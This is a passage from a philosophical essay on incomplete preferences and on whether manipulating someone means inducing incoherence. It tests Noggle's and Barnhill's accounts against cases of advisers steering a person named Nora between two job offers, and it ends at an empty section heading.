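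Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, formulates a principle that forbids this. Negative Dominance states that if someone prefers gamble $f$ to gamble $g$, she prefers some possible outcome of $f$ to some possible outcome of $g$:

$$f \succ g \;\Rightarrow\; o \succ o' \text{ for some outcome } o \text{ of } f \text{ and some outcome } o' \text{ of } g$$

In *Of marbles and matchsticks*, Lederman limits the principle to people who prefer one gamble to another only because of how they rank the prizes. It does not apply to someone who enjoys tossing coins or wants to avoid making a decision.

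Negative Dominance is hard to dispute for people with complete preferences. If they do not prefer one outcome to another, they rank the second at least as high as the first. The principle then requires only that they rank $g$ at least as high as $f$ if they rank every outcome of $g$ at least as high as every outcome of $f$.

Perhaps Nora's mistake is to use averages. Lederman's main example concerns Mira, who collects matchsticks and marbles and has not settled how to trade one for the other. In Lederman's Hard Game, she gains 4 matchsticks and loses 2 marbles on heads, and loses 2 matchsticks and gains 4 marbles on tails. She prefers neither result to what she has. On average she gains one of each, but the same is true of a game in which she gains 4 of each on heads and loses 2 of each on tails. The averages don't show that every result of the Hard Game involves a trade she cannot rank.

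### How Independence leads to the same conflict

Lederman shows that rejecting averages in general does not remove the problem, because it returns with Independence, the standard axiom that mixing two gambles with the same third one leaves their ranking unchanged. For any gambles $f$, $g$ and $h$, and any probability $\alpha$ strictly between 0 and 1:

$$f \succcurlyeq g \iff \alpha f + (1-\alpha)h \succcurlyeq \alpha g + (1-\alpha)h$$

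The left side of the second comparison is a gamble that gives the prizes of $f$ with probability $\alpha$ and those of $h$ otherwise.

The argument also assumes that Mira values each extra marble equally, values each extra matchstick equally, and neither likes nor dislikes risk. So if a gamble's prizes differ only in marbles, or only in matchsticks, she is indifferent between taking the gamble and getting its average prize for certain. Lederman calls this Unidimensional Expectations. It does not apply to the Hard Game, where the prizes differ in both.

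The argument starts with what Mira has now and ends with the Hard Game. Each pair below gives the change in matchsticks, then the change in marbles. The outcomes in each row are equally likely.

| Stage | Possible results | Compared with the stage above |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Keep what she has | (0, 0) | |
| 2. Roll a four-sided die | (4, 0), (−4, 0), (0, 4), (0, −4) | Indifferent |
| 3. Improve two results | (4, 0), (−4, 4), (0, 4), (4, −4) | Prefers stage 3 |
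| 4. Play the Hard Game | (−2, 4), (4, −2) | Indifferent |

- **From stage 1 to stage 2.** Mira is indifferent between what she has and an even chance of gaining or losing 4 matchsticks. The same is true of marbles. Independence lets us combine the two gambles into one die roll, which she ranks level with what she has.
- **From stage 2 to stage 3.** When she would have lost 4 matchsticks, she now also gains 4 marbles. When she would have lost 4 marbles, she now also gains 4 matchsticks. Nothing gets worse, so she prefers the new die roll.
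- **From stage 3 to stage 4.** Two of the results, (−4, 4) and (0, 4), differ only in matchsticks and average (−2, 4). The other two differ only in marbles and average (4, −2). Independence lets us replace each pair with its average, which produces the Hard Game.

Mira must therefore prefer the Hard Game to what she has, although she prefers neither of its prizes. This violates Negative Dominance.

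Lederman proves that the conflict also arises for people without Mira's unusual tastes, such as those who dislike risk or who value each extra item less than the one before. Another version covers people who use two exchange rates and rank outcomes only when both agree, much as Nora does with her weightings. The conflict could disappear if Mira had preference gaps about giving up marbles for matchsticks but not about the reverse, though it is hard to see why the gaps would be one-sided.

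### Why this is a different puzzle

Negative Dominance allows Nora to prefer the second envelope in Hare's case because she prefers A plus $1,000, which the second envelope might contain, to A, which the first might contain. These contracts correspond to different sides of the coin, but that does not matter. In the Hard Game, by contrast, Mira does not prefer any possible prize to what she has, and swapping heads and tails would not change that.

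Lederman proves that someone with incomplete preferences can satisfy both Stochastic Dominance and Negative Dominance. Such a person would take the extra $1,000 in Hare's case but need not prefer the coin toss to the teaching post. She could even be indifferent between a gamble and its average whenever she can rank all the gamble's prizes against one another. But she would have to give up Independence.

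A defender of Negative Dominance has to explain why the gaps in Mira's preferences should by themselves make her violate Independence, for instance by denying that she should be indifferent between stages 3 and 4. This is harder than it may seem, because even the many critics of Independence who think rational people may dislike risk in ways the axiom forbids usually allow people to be neutral about risk too, and Mira is neutral.

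Giving up Negative Dominance also has a drawback. Nora may take C when she can choose among all three jobs, since she prefers neither of the others to it. It seems strange that she may not take C when the alternative is a coin toss between the other two. Isaac Levi's theory avoids this result by allowing her to choose only an option that is best on some admissible weighting. A is best on the first weighting, B is best on the second, and C is not best on either or any mixture of them, so she may not take C from the three. Lederman finds this implausible, because Nora may choose C when the only alternative is A or the only alternative is B.

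Francis and Gustafsson defend violations of Negative Dominance with a more ordinary example. A new employee can choose $160,000 a year with 35 days of vacation, or a coin toss between $100,000 with 55 days and $200,000 with 5 days. The coin toss averages $150,000 and 30 days. If each extra dollar is worth as much to her as the last, and so is each extra day, she would presumably prefer the first package, since it offers more of both than the coin toss does on average. She might do so even if she does not prefer it to either of the packages the toss could give her.

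Nora's preference for the toss over C has a similar explanation. A beats C by 10 to 7 on her first weighting, and B beats C by 8 to 5 on her second, so on either weighting the toss could give her a better job than C. Negative Dominance requires a single pair of outcomes that both weightings rank the same way, and it is not clear why her preference should need one.

### A dominance argument about value

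Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *Share the Sugar*, use Negative Dominance to argue that there are no gaps in value. Their argument concerns which lives and outcomes are better, not what anyone prefers. It has four main premises:

- **Negative Dominance.** If no possible outcome of one lottery is at least as good as any possible outcome of another, the first lottery is not better.
- **Personal Good.** Suppose each person has the same chance of existing in two lotteries. If one lottery stochastically dominates the other for some people, and is equally good for everyone else, it is better overall.
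- **Incomparability Transmission.** If two outcomes differ only in which life one person has, and those lives are incomparable for that person, the outcomes are incomparable overall.
- **Small Improvements.** If an outcome is incomparable with two others, it remains so after some slight improvement or worsening of one person's life.

To see the conflict, suppose that Nora's weightings describe how good each job would be both for her and for her friend Omar. The numbers in brackets are the sums of Nora's and Omar's scores on each weighting.

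| Lottery | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First | Nora gets A, Omar gets B (16, 12) | Nora gets B, Omar gets A (16, 12) |
| Second | Nora gets A plus $1,000, Omar gets A (21, 9) | Both get B (12, 16) |

Omar has an even chance of A or B in both lotteries. Nora has the same chances in the first lottery, but in the second she also gets $1,000 if she gets A. Personal Good therefore implies that the second lottery is better. But neither of its outcomes is comparable with either outcome of the first, so Negative Dominance implies that it is not better. The last two premises supply the incomparable outcomes, so the proof does not depend on adding scores.

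Tarsney and colleagues conclude that if the premises are true, no two lives are incomparable in value for a person. They extend the argument to groups of people and to comparisons between existing and not existing. They also argue that, given further assumptions including transitivity, a complete ranking of outcomes would imply a complete ranking of lotteries that have finitely many outcomes and whose probabilities are rational numbers.

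A defender of incomparability could reject Personal Good. An egalitarian might prefer a lottery that leaves two people equally well off on either result over one that gives each slightly better prospects but guarantees inequality. Someone might also doubt that a lottery can be good for a person apart from the life she ends up with. Tarsney and colleagues point out that neither objection has much to do with incomparability. They also suggest that making an outcome of the first lottery worse, instead of improving the second lottery, can often avoid the egalitarian objection.

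They think a defender would more naturally reject Negative Dominance. One replacement requires only that, on every admissible way of completing the rankings, some outcome of the better lottery beats some outcome of the other. The second lottery passes this test on Nora's weightings because its heads outcome is better on her first weighting and its tails outcome is better on her second. This response is especially natural for people who explain apparent incomparability by vagueness. It is also open to people who think that overall value only summarizes what is good for each person, and can leave out something that matters when we compare lotteries.

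Negative Dominance and Personal Good also conflict in some cases with infinitely many possible outcomes, even if all outcomes are comparable. One lottery can be better than another for every possible person, giving each a better chance of a good life if that person exists, yet be certain to produce a negative total of well-being while the other is certain to produce a positive total. Either at least one of the principles needs an exception, or we need a different way to judge totals in such cases. This weakens the argument against incomparability, though a principle could fail in infinite cases and still hold for a coin toss.

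### Incoherent gaps or a mistaken rule

These results rule out combinations of principles, but they do not establish which principle to reject. They do give completeness an advantage, because someone with complete preferences can satisfy both Independence and Negative Dominance in ordinary finite cases, while someone with gaps like Nora's or Mira's generally cannot if she also treats gambles that vary in only one respect in the usual way.

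This advantage is limited, because Nora has a good reason to reject Negative Dominance. Her averaging rule satisfies Independence, and each weighting explains why the coin toss is better than C. The explanation is less helpful to someone who thinks that gaps do not come from several weightings. That person may have to either accept an unexplained preference for the toss or give up Independence.

Lederman regards the puzzle as some evidence for completeness, but not strong evidence. How good a job is may be more basic than how good a gamble on it is. We can compare two bundles of dollar bills by counting them, and trouble ranking casino bets gives us no reason to doubt the count. Similarly, trouble ranking gambles on jobs may be little evidence about whether one job must be better than another.

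Even if value were complete, Nora's lack of a preference between the jobs would not necessarily be incoherent, since she might not know which is better. If value is incomplete, the case against her is weaker still. Suppose nothing else is at stake, and she knows that neither job is better and that they are not equally good. Lederman asks what reason anyone could give her to form a preference.

Lederman also notes that completeness differs from more familiar requirements of coherence, which a person can satisfy by giving up an attitude. Someone who intends to shop but not to get on the bike she needs to get there can become coherent by giving up her intention to shop. Nora can complete her preferences only by forming a new attitude.

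## What it would mean to induce incoherence

Even if Nora's preferential gap is coherent, an adviser could still make her attitudes less coherent. On one family of theories, manipulation is close to this, because a manipulator tries to move someone away from certain ideals for beliefs, desires and emotions. To apply these theories to Nora, we need to know which of those ideals concern coherence alone, and what would make her fall short of one.

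### Three levers

*Manipulative Actions* (Noggle 1996) starts from eight cases that look like manipulation but seem to have little in common. They include a swindler posing as a police officer, Iago playing on Othello's jealousy, Satan tempting a fasting Christ, and an adult sulking to get his way. In another, students supposedly conditioned the psychologist B. F. Skinner to lecture from the hallway by paying attention only when he stepped toward the door. Only some of the cases involve lies, but Noggle suggests that in all of them someone tries to lead another person astray.

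The manipulator can pull three "levers", each with its own ideals:

- **Belief.** A person's beliefs should be true, and she should attend to the ones that are relevant to her situation. Lies violate the first ideal and red herrings violate the second.
- **Desire.** Her desires should conform to her beliefs about what she has most reason to do.
- **Emotion.** Her emotions should be appropriate, and they should make things stand out to her only as much as those things matter. Suppose Jill fears a layoff. Jack manipulates her if he reminds her of it so that anxiety will make her give in about whose family to visit for the holidays.

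Acting manipulatively means trying to move someone's beliefs, desires or emotions away from these ideals. We can call this an ideal-deviation account. Noggle adds in a footnote that few people have ideal attitudes, so trying to move someone further from the ideals also counts as manipulative.

Whether an influence is manipulative depends on its direction, not the technique. Noggle does not count it as manipulation when a therapist uses conditioning to give a patient desires that fit the patient's own beliefs about her reasons, although the students used the same technique to manipulate Skinner.

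Reasonable people disagree about which emotions are appropriate and which facts are relevant, so Noggle uses the influencer's own view of what would be ideal for the other person. This keeps manipulation parallel to lying, since someone who asserts what he believes to be false is lying even if it turns out to be true. It also means that people can know whether they are acting manipulatively. On this account, a sincere racist who stirs up racial fears does not manipulate anyone, though Noggle condemns him for his racism. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, objects that the account does not make clear whether influencers must make some effort to take the other person's point of view. Werner argues that the account cannot be both plausible and definite enough if it doesn't matter whether the influencer's view of the ideal is valid.

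### When reasons favor neither job

Noggle describes two ways to fall short of the ideal for desire. Conditioning can make someone want to do something she sees no reason to do, as Skinner supposedly came to want to move toward the door. Her desire to do what she believes she has most reason to do can also be too weak, which Noggle calls motivational akrasia. The usual example is temptation, where she knows which option is better but wants another more.

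Suppose Nora believes that her reasons favor neither job. A remark from an adviser then leaves her wanting the hospital post more, without changing that belief. Whether her desires now fall short depends on what "conform" means:

- On a weak reading, if she believes she has most reason to take a job, she should want that job most. She has no such belief, so her new desire cannot violate this.
- On a middle reading, she should also want a job only if she believes she has some reason to take it. She does see reasons for the hospital post, so she meets this condition too.
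- On a strong reading, she should want one job most only if she believes she has most reason to take it. Her new desire violates this.

Noggle does not choose between these readings, but his examples need only the first two. The strong reading is also hard to accept. If someone thinks two desserts are equally worth ordering but wants the cake a little more, nothing seems wrong with her.

We might instead require the strength of her desires to match the strength of the reasons she thinks she has. Then someone who thought the reasons for each job equally strong should want both jobs equally. But Nora cannot rank the reasons, even as equal, so there is no ratio for her desires to match.

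The adviser might also persuade her that the hospital post is better. If her desire follows her new belief, it conforms to the ideal for desire. Any fault must then lie in the belief, which may be false or rest on something irrelevant.

### From faulty attitudes to mistakes

Anne Barnhill proposed a different version of the account in 2014. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), Barnhill's definition requires direct influence on someone's attitudes. The person must also actually fall short of the ideals, in a way that typically, or probably in the circumstances, goes against her self-interest. Barnhill thinks we use the word "manipulation" inconsistently, sometimes judging by the influencer's ideals and sometimes not.

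The self-interest condition is hard to apply to Nora. If neither job is better for her, it's unclear how wanting one of them more could go against her interests. The condition also seems to exclude cases of manipulating someone for that person's own good, or without harming them.

Noggle has since replaced his 1996 account with a broader one. His 2025 book *Manipulation* defines manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake. This helps explain manipulative pressure, which is hard to explain on the 1996 account because someone who gives in to nagging may have no false beliefs or inappropriate emotions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noggle holds that such pressure works because its target chooses akratically, doing something she believes is not the best option. On the broader account, choosing akratically and adopting a faulty attitude are both mistakes.

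Noggle (2026) restates the theory in *The Mistake Account of Manipulation*, part of a debate with Shlomo Cohen in the Journal of Practical Ethics. Cohen doubts that manipulative pressure always works through akrasia, and questions whether a mistake is bad in the way manipulation is. People often experience manipulation as a violation, but making a mistake does not usually feel like one.

The appeal to akrasia is limited in cases like Nora's, because she can act akratically only if she thinks another option is better than the one she takes, and she thinks neither job is better than the other. If an adviser nags her into taking the hospital post, she may be giving in to pressure, but she is not acting against her judgement about which job to take.

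### Requirements on desire

Only some of Noggle's ideals are structural. We can tell which by asking whether an observer could check them from a person's attitudes alone.

| Ideal | Can we check it from her attitudes alone? |
|---|---|
| Her beliefs are true | No, we need to know about the world |
| She attends to what is relevant | No, we need to know about her situation |
| Her emotions are appropriate | In part: we can check that she believes there is a danger when she is afraid, but not that the danger is real |
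| Her desires conform to her beliefs about her reasons | Yes |
| She does not choose akratically | Yes, if we count her intentions among her attitudes |

The ideal for desire is therefore the main structural part of the 1996 account, but other structural requirements apply to desires too. The most familiar is instrumental. If someone wants an end $E$ and believes that $M$ is a means to it, she should want $M$. We can write this as a ban on a combination of attitudes:

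$$\text{not: } \big(\text{wants } E\big) \text{ and } \big(\text{believes } M \text{ is a means to } E\big) \text{ and not } \big(\text{wants } M\big)$$

Philosophers call this a wide-scope requirement because it applies to the combination of attitudes, not to any one of them. Suppose Nora wants to humiliate a rival and believes that taking the research post would do it. She can become coherent either by wanting the post for that reason or by giving up the wish to humiliate her rival. She is therefore not required to pursue a bad end just because she has it.

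It needs two qualifications. First, it should apply only when Nora notices the connection between means and end. Sleeping in the laboratory would shorten her commute, but if that has never occurred to her, she isn't incoherent for not wanting to sleep there. Second, the end must be something she wants for its own sake. If she wants money only because she thinks it will make her happy, she need not want a well-paid job that would make her miserable.

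Even with these qualifications, the requirement can seem too strong. John Broome and Ralph Wedgwood give the example of someone who wants to be rid of her hunger and knows that killing herself would achieve this. A defender of the requirement can reply that she probably wants food for its own sake, not the absence of hunger, and death would not bring her food.

Other requirements connect desires with judgements and intentions:

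- If someone believes she has a reason to do something, she should have some desire to do it.
- If she believes she ought to do it, she should want to do it more than any available alternative.
- If she wants most to do something and believes she can, she should intend to do it, though she may sometimes put off forming the intention.
- In that case, she should also not intend anything she believes would rule it out.

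Conflicting desires are not incoherent in the way that conflicting beliefs are. Nora may want both jobs even though she can take only one. But cyclic preferences seem incoherent, even when they never affect a choice because a job the person prefers to all those in the cycle is always available.

Nora can meet all these requirements even though her preferences have a gap. She sees reasons for each job and wants each. She does not believe she ought to take one in particular, and she does not want one more than the other.

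### Does completeness belong on the list?

A person can be incoherent because she lacks an attitude. If she wants an end and believes that something is a means to it, but does not want the means, she is incoherent because two attitudes she has require a third. So we can't conclude that a gap in someone's preferences is coherent just because attitudes cannot clash with one that is missing.

Nothing in Nora's attitudes requires a preference in this way. She cares about what research offers and about what hospital work offers, and she accepts two ways of trading them off. To find a conflict, defenders of completeness have to add possible trades or principles about gambles, and their arguments then have disputed premises. So if completeness is a requirement of coherence, it has less direct support than the instrumental requirement.

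Some gaps in a person's preferences clash with her other attitudes. If Nora believed that she ought to take the hospital post but had no preference for it, she would be incoherent. The requirement that connects desires with judgements already explains why, so we do not need completeness to criticize such gaps. Completeness would make a difference only in cases like Nora's actual one, where her other attitudes do not settle what she should prefer.

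The best course is to leave completeness off the list of coherence requirements and note what would change if it were included. If completeness is a requirement, an adviser who leads Nora to prefer one of the two jobs, whichever it is, removes a violation. An adviser who talks someone out of a settled preference, so that they can no longer rank the options, creates one.

### A test for induced incoherence

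To induce incoherence is to cause someone to violate a requirement of structural rationality, or to violate it more than before. This is different from exploiting incoherence that already exists. The dean who led the professor around a circle of three contracts exploited her cyclic preferences to take $60 from her, but they were just as cyclic before the two met. Someone could also induce incoherence and gain nothing, for instance by talking Nora out of her intention to sign the hospital contract by Friday while she still intends to take the job and believes she must sign by then.

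We should also distinguish a person's attitudes at one time from her choices over time. Suppose a broker talks Nora into swapping the research post at $1,000 above its original salary for the hospital post, and then swapping the hospital post for the research post at its original salary. He has not made her attitudes incoherent at any moment, but if there is a structural requirement against such a series of choices, he has made her conduct over time incoherent.

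A similar problem arises when someone's answers to different questions conflict. Kim's *The Locality and Globality of Instrumental Rationality* describes an experiment in which college students compared a job that paid $31,500 with 15 vacation days and one that paid $36,500 with 5. Most chose the job with the higher salary. But when asked what salary would make a job with 5 vacation days exactly as good as the first job, most gave a figure above $36,500, which implies that they preferred the first job.

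Kim takes such reversals as evidence that people often construct their preferences for the decision at hand. If so, an adviser who changes how Nora approaches her choice might change her answer without contradicting any preference she already had. Kim argues that the basic demand of rationality is coherence within a single decision. Coherence across all possible decisions would require people to consider complete descriptions of the world, which nobody can grasp. Kim still gives coherence across decisions a role, but treats rationality as a matter of degree. On this view, a conflict within one decision is better evidence of induced incoherence than a conflict between two decisions.

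The comparison with a person's earlier state matters because people are rarely fully coherent. Suppose Nora intends to take the hospital post and knows that she must sign a contract, resign from her current job and find a flat to do so, but she doesn't intend to do any of these. An adviser gets her to intend the first two. She is still not fully coherent, but the adviser has made her more coherent than she was.

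We can usually compare Nora's attitudes before and after the influence, but this fails if they were already changing. If she is about to realize that she hasn't planned to resign, and someone distracts her, she is no less coherent than before, but she is less coherent than she would have been without the distraction. Werner states Noggle's account in terms of what would have happened without the influence. That comparison is better here because it separates the influencer's effect from changes that were going to happen anyway.

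We can put the comparison more exactly. Let $V_0$ be the set of structural violations Nora would have without the influence, and $V_1$ the set she has with it. If each violation is all-or-nothing:

- The influence induces some incoherence if $V_1$ contains a violation that is not in $V_0$.
- It makes her less coherent overall if, in addition, $V_1$ still contains everything in $V_0$.

Comparisons of coherence, like preferences, can be incomplete. If the influence removes one violation and adds another, we cannot say whether she is less coherent overall unless we can weigh the two against each other.

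Finally, someone can try to cause incoherence without causing it. On Noggle's account, trying is enough for manipulation, and whether an influencer is trying depends on what they believe. Suppose an adviser thinks that gaps are irrational and tries to talk Nora's friend out of a settled preference so that he is left with a gap. On this account, the adviser acts manipulatively even if gaps are rational and the friend ignores the advice, though the adviser has then induced no incoherence.

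Someone can also cause incoherence without trying to. Suppose Nora intends to take the hospital post but does not know that she must sign by Friday, and she does not intend to sign this week. If a friend tells her about the deadline, she is incoherent until she forms the intention to sign. The friend has caused this by telling her something she needed to know. This is not manipulation, so inducing incoherence is not sufficient for manipulation. Noggle's account gives the right answer because the friend is trying to help Nora act on her plan.

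But requiring an attempt may exclude too much. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk argues that manipulators usually want people to do something in particular, and that any violation of norms is only a side effect. For example, a cafeteria manager who places salads where students will notice them wants them to eat better, not to reason badly. Marcia Baron holds that recklessness about how one influences people can be enough. In *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, Graff (2025) points out that when algorithms select what people see online, we often cannot identify any manipulative intention or attitude. We should therefore ask separately whether an influence made someone less coherent and whether anyone was trying to do that.

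### The case for a structural test and its limits

The main attraction of this test is that we can apply it without knowing what is good for the person. We may be unable to say which job is better for Nora, because neither may be. The test also doesn't require an objective account of which emotions are appropriate or which facts are relevant.

The standards can also be the person's own. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck asked participants which standard axioms of choice they wanted their decisions to satisfy, then had them make choices between lotteries that might violate those axioms. Many wanted to follow the axioms and revised choices that conflicted with them. Nielsen and Rehbeck count a violation as a mistake only if the person would not stand by it after understanding what the axiom implies. If an influencer causes someone to make such a mistake, that person can object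 by a standard she accepts. But the finding does not apply to people who understand an axiom and reject it, as someone in Nora's position might reject completeness.

The test's greatest weakness is that it misses most deception. Once Othello believes that Desdemona has been unfaithful, his jealousy fits his beliefs. If an adviser lies to Nora about the hospital's finances, she can adjust her plans and remain coherent. Noggle's full account covers these cases because it includes the truth of beliefs as well as their coherence.

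Pressure can also leave a person coherent. The thesis *Manipulation and Influence* reports that Barnhill distinguishes manipulation that produces a non-ideal response from manipulation that changes the situation so that the ideal response is the one the manipulator wants. In the thesis's example of the second kind, a child badgers her father for a toy until buying it becomes his best option, because nothing else will stop her. He need not act against his judgement, so Noggle's appeal to akrasia does not obviously cover him.

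In other cases, the influencer gives people good reasons. Klenk describes a politician who does not care about the environment but offers sound arguments for protecting it to win votes. *Manipulation and Influence* describes Bill, who wants a promotion that Ben might also get. Bill gives Ben several good reasons to resign, such as a long commute, but does not mention the possible promotion. Ben quits, and his attitudes may be fully coherent. Not everyone will call both cases manipulation, but if either is, manipulation does not require inducing incoherence.

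Some philosophers therefore look at how an influence relates to a person's reasons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Moti Gorin defines manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons, and Massimo Renzo defines it as intentional interference with someone's efforts to respond to her reasons. These views can explain what is wrong with a lie that leaves its victim coherent, but their proponents first have to settle which reasons count, such as those the person actually has or those she believes she has. In *Protecting Minds*, Douglas (2026) defends a right against actions that significantly alter someone's mental states through processes that are insensitive to the relevant reasons. Such a process could violate the right even if it left her attitudes coherent.

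Barnhill has since questioned how much depends on the definition. Jongepier and Klenk, in *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, summarize her argument that when people call an influence manipulative, we should work out which feature of it worries them and whether that feature is a problem. They might worry that it causes incoherence. Nora might worry instead that someone else decided which career she would have, even if her attitudes were as coherent as before.

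## Steering within a gap: test cases

Nora still has no preference between the research post (A), which scores 10 and 4 on her two weightings, and the hospital post (B), which scores 6 and 8. Someone can try to change her choice, her beliefs or her weightings. We test whether an influence makes her less coherent by comparing the structural violations she has under it with those she would have had without it.

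If rationality requires complete preferences, she starts with one violation for each pair of jobs she cannot rank, and if it permits gaps, she starts with none. The table gives the results for seven cases.

| Influence | If rationality permits gaps | If rationality requires completeness |
|---|---|---|
| An adviser lists B first, and Nora takes it | No change | No change, since the gap remains |
| A broker leads her through a series of swaps from A to A minus $6,000 | Her attitudes stay coherent, but philosophers dispute whether her series of choices is rational | No new fault in her attitudes, since the swaps exploit gaps she already had |
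| Two framings of the same offers produce opposite choices | No change | No change, since the gap remains |
| An adviser falsely claims that B is better on every count | No change | She can now rank the jobs as she sees them, but not as they are |
| True but one-sided reminders lead her to drop a weighting | No change | More coherent |
| Confusing talk turns a settled preference into a gap | No change | Less coherent |
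| An adviser leads her into a cycle of strict preferences | Less coherent | New incoherence, though some gaps close |

### Choices that change while preferences stay the same

Suppose an adviser gives Nora a page describing both offers, with the hospital post at the top, and she takes the hospital post. She had to take one of the jobs, and neither choice would have gone against her preferences. She still cannot rank them. If this gap in her preferences is a fault, she had it before she saw the page, and the page did not change it.

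The result would be different if she came to believe that the hospital post was better because it was listed first. If she also thought that the order had nothing to do with the quality of the jobs, she would hold a belief that she herself regarded as groundless, and her attitudes would conflict. But the order of the list can tip her choice without giving her any such belief.

Nora may have reasoned well. Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, argues that nudges often rely on heuristics that are good rules to reason with. "Take the first acceptable offer" could be a good rule for someone who has thought for weeks without forming a preference. Parmer worries that a nudge's designer can count on Nora to follow such a rule, and so get her to guide herself toward the designer's ends. This worry applies even if Nora is coherent.

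Framing is a harder case because it can produce choices that look inconsistent. Suppose the hospital post would keep Nora on call one evening in five. On Monday an adviser tells her the post would leave four evenings in five free, and she says she would take it. On Tuesday a colleague tells her it would keep her on call one evening in five, and she says she would take the research post instead. She has violated description invariance, the principle that equivalent descriptions should lead to the same choice.

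In the best-known example, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programs to fight a disease expected to kill 600. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. People tended to choose the certain program when the question described the outcomes as lives saved, and the gamble when it described the same outcomes as deaths. Many researchers regard such reversals as clear evidence of irrationality.

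McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, reply that this verdict assumes complete preferences. If a person can rank every pair of options, exact ties should be rare, so if she chooses differently under two descriptions, she has almost certainly gone against her own ranking at least once. But if she cannot rank the two options, she can choose one under the first description and the other under the second without ever choosing something worse than an available alternative. Sher and McKenzie (2022), in *Incomplete Preferences and Rational Framing Effects*, call such choices "frame-dependent but never suboptimal".

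They trace gaps to two sources. One is imprecision, as when someone counts a point on one feature as worth between two and three points on another. She would then prefer an option that scores 5 on both features to one that scores 4 on the first and 6 on the second, but she could not rank it against one that scores 4 and 7.5. The other is conflict between values, as with Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who was torn between supporting his mother and leaving to fight the Nazis. When values conflict, a description may influence a choice by bringing one set of values to mind. Hearing about free evenings might lead Nora to use her second weighting, and hearing about being on call might lead her to use her first.

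The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez argues that rational people facing such a conflict should be able to look at their choice from each perspective. That might justify some framing effects, but McKenzie and colleagues admit that showing that any particular effect reflects this ability would take much more work. Nora's reversal over the evenings may be only a response to wording. Even if it is, the structural verdict doesn't change, because it requires only that neither choice went against her preferences.

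A study of how people value a mug gives some evidence that framing effects and gaps occur together. In *Choices Without Preferences*, Sher, Müller-Trede and McKenzie (2025) asked 116 students for the smallest sum they would take instead of a university mug, and the average answer was $9.50. They asked another 115 for the largest sum at which they would still take the mug, and the average was $7.36. If every student had an exact value for the mug, the averages should have been about the same. The researchers favor the explanation that people are reluctant to commit to either option within a range where they are unsure. However, different students answered each question, so we cannot work out from the averages how wide any one student's range was.

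Equivalent descriptions can also convey different information. If hospital recruiters usually mention free evenings only when the workload is light, a recruiter who mentions them gives Nora evidence of a light workload. She could then reasonably respond to the description even if her preferences were complete.

McKenzie and colleagues report that participants in framing experiments often do not find it unreasonable to respond differently to different frames, and that arguments for and against description invariance barely change their views. But in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, many participants revised choices that violated axioms they accepted. So we cannot assume that Nora would consider her reversal a mistake if someone pointed it out.

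### Filling a gap and opening one

Suppose an adviser falsely tells Nora that the hospital post is better on every count, including laboratory time and freedom to choose her own projects. She believes him, and on her new beliefs the hospital post scores 12 and 8 against the other post's 10 and 4. She now prefers the hospital post, as she should if those scores are right, so the lie has not made her incoherent.

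The lie has changed her picture of the hospital post but not her weightings. If someone described the real post to her under another name, she still could not rank it against the research post. So if completeness is a requirement, she still does not meet it, though the lie may seem to have helped because she can now rank the two jobs. The lie would create a conflict only if it contradicted something she still believed, such as a memory of touring the hospital and finding no laboratory.

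One-sided reminders can change the weightings themselves. Suppose an adviser spends a month sending Nora true stories about patients the hospital has helped, and never mentions research. She gradually comes to rule out her first weighting. On the second, the hospital post scores 8 and the research post 4, so she now prefers the hospital post.

To check whether this has made her less coherent, let $u_1$ and $u_2$ be a job's scores on the two weightings. Her rule for preferring X to Y changes as follows:

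$$\text{Before: } u_1(X) > u_1(Y) \text{ and } u_2(X) > u_2(Y)$$

$$\text{After: } u_2(X) > u_2(Y)$$

She keeps every preference she had, because a job that was ahead on both weightings is still ahead on the second. Her preferences cannot form a cycle, because scores that keep rising never return to where they started. She has no gaps left, since any two jobs either have different scores or tie. If she ranks gambles by their average score on the second weighting, she avoids the conflicts between principles about risk that affect people with gaps.

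If rationality permits gaps, Nora therefore violated no requirements before the reminders and violates none after them. If rationality requires completeness, the reminders removed violations and added none. Either way, we can't condemn the result using the structural test. This assumes that her beliefs about her reasons changed along with her preferences. If she still believes that her reasons favor neither job, she violates only the strong reading of the requirement on desire, which is hard to accept anyway.

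The same argument would apply if the adviser had sent her stories about scientific discoveries and she had dropped her second weighting instead. She would then prefer the research post by 10 to 6. The two campaigns would lead her to different careers but be equally acceptable by the standard of coherence. The test would also give the same result if she had dropped the weighting because of a drug, or after a year of careful thought.

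Filling a gap can make someone's preferences intransitive, though. Suppose an adviser gets Nora to prefer B to A but changes none of her other preferences. She prefers A to A minus $1,000, so transitivity requires her to prefer B to A minus $1,000. But she still has a gap between those two. Dropping a weighting avoids this problem because it changes all the related comparisons together.

Nora could also narrow her weightings through her own choices. *Choices Without Preferences* suggests that a person could treat past choices as precedents by remembering upper and lower limits on one feature's weight. If Nora allowed mixtures of her two weightings, choosing B over A would limit the first weighting's share to at most one half, and later choices could narrow the range further. If she can coherently settle her values this way, the result is just as coherent when an adviser brings it about.

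Confusing talk can instead remove a preference. Suppose the research institute offers $5,000 more, so that its post beats the hospital's by 15 to 6 on one weighting and 9 to 8 on the other, and Nora prefers it. A hospital recruiter then talks at length about pensions, prestige and the true value of money. She cannot follow him, but afterwards she can't rule out a third weighting, which gives the research post 7 and the hospital post 11, so she no longer prefers either job.

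If rationality permits gaps, Nora is as coherent as before, because a rule that requires three weightings to agree is just as transitive as one that requires two. If rationality requires completeness, the recruiter has made her less coherent, but a friend would have done the same by raising an excellent question about research careers that she had never considered, if it left her equally unsure. On that view, if we judged influences only by their effect on coherence, we would have to count the one-sided reminders as an improvement and the friend's question as a harm. Coherence is therefore a poor measure of whether someone has treated Nora well, even if rationality requires completeness.

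Confusion can also cause incoherence that both sides would recognize. The recruiter might confuse Nora so that she no longer prefers the research post to the hospital post when it comes with $6,000 extra, but still prefers it when it comes with $5,000 extra. Her preferences would then be intransitive, because she also prefers the research post with $6,000 extra to the same post with $5,000 extra.

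### A cycle for contrast

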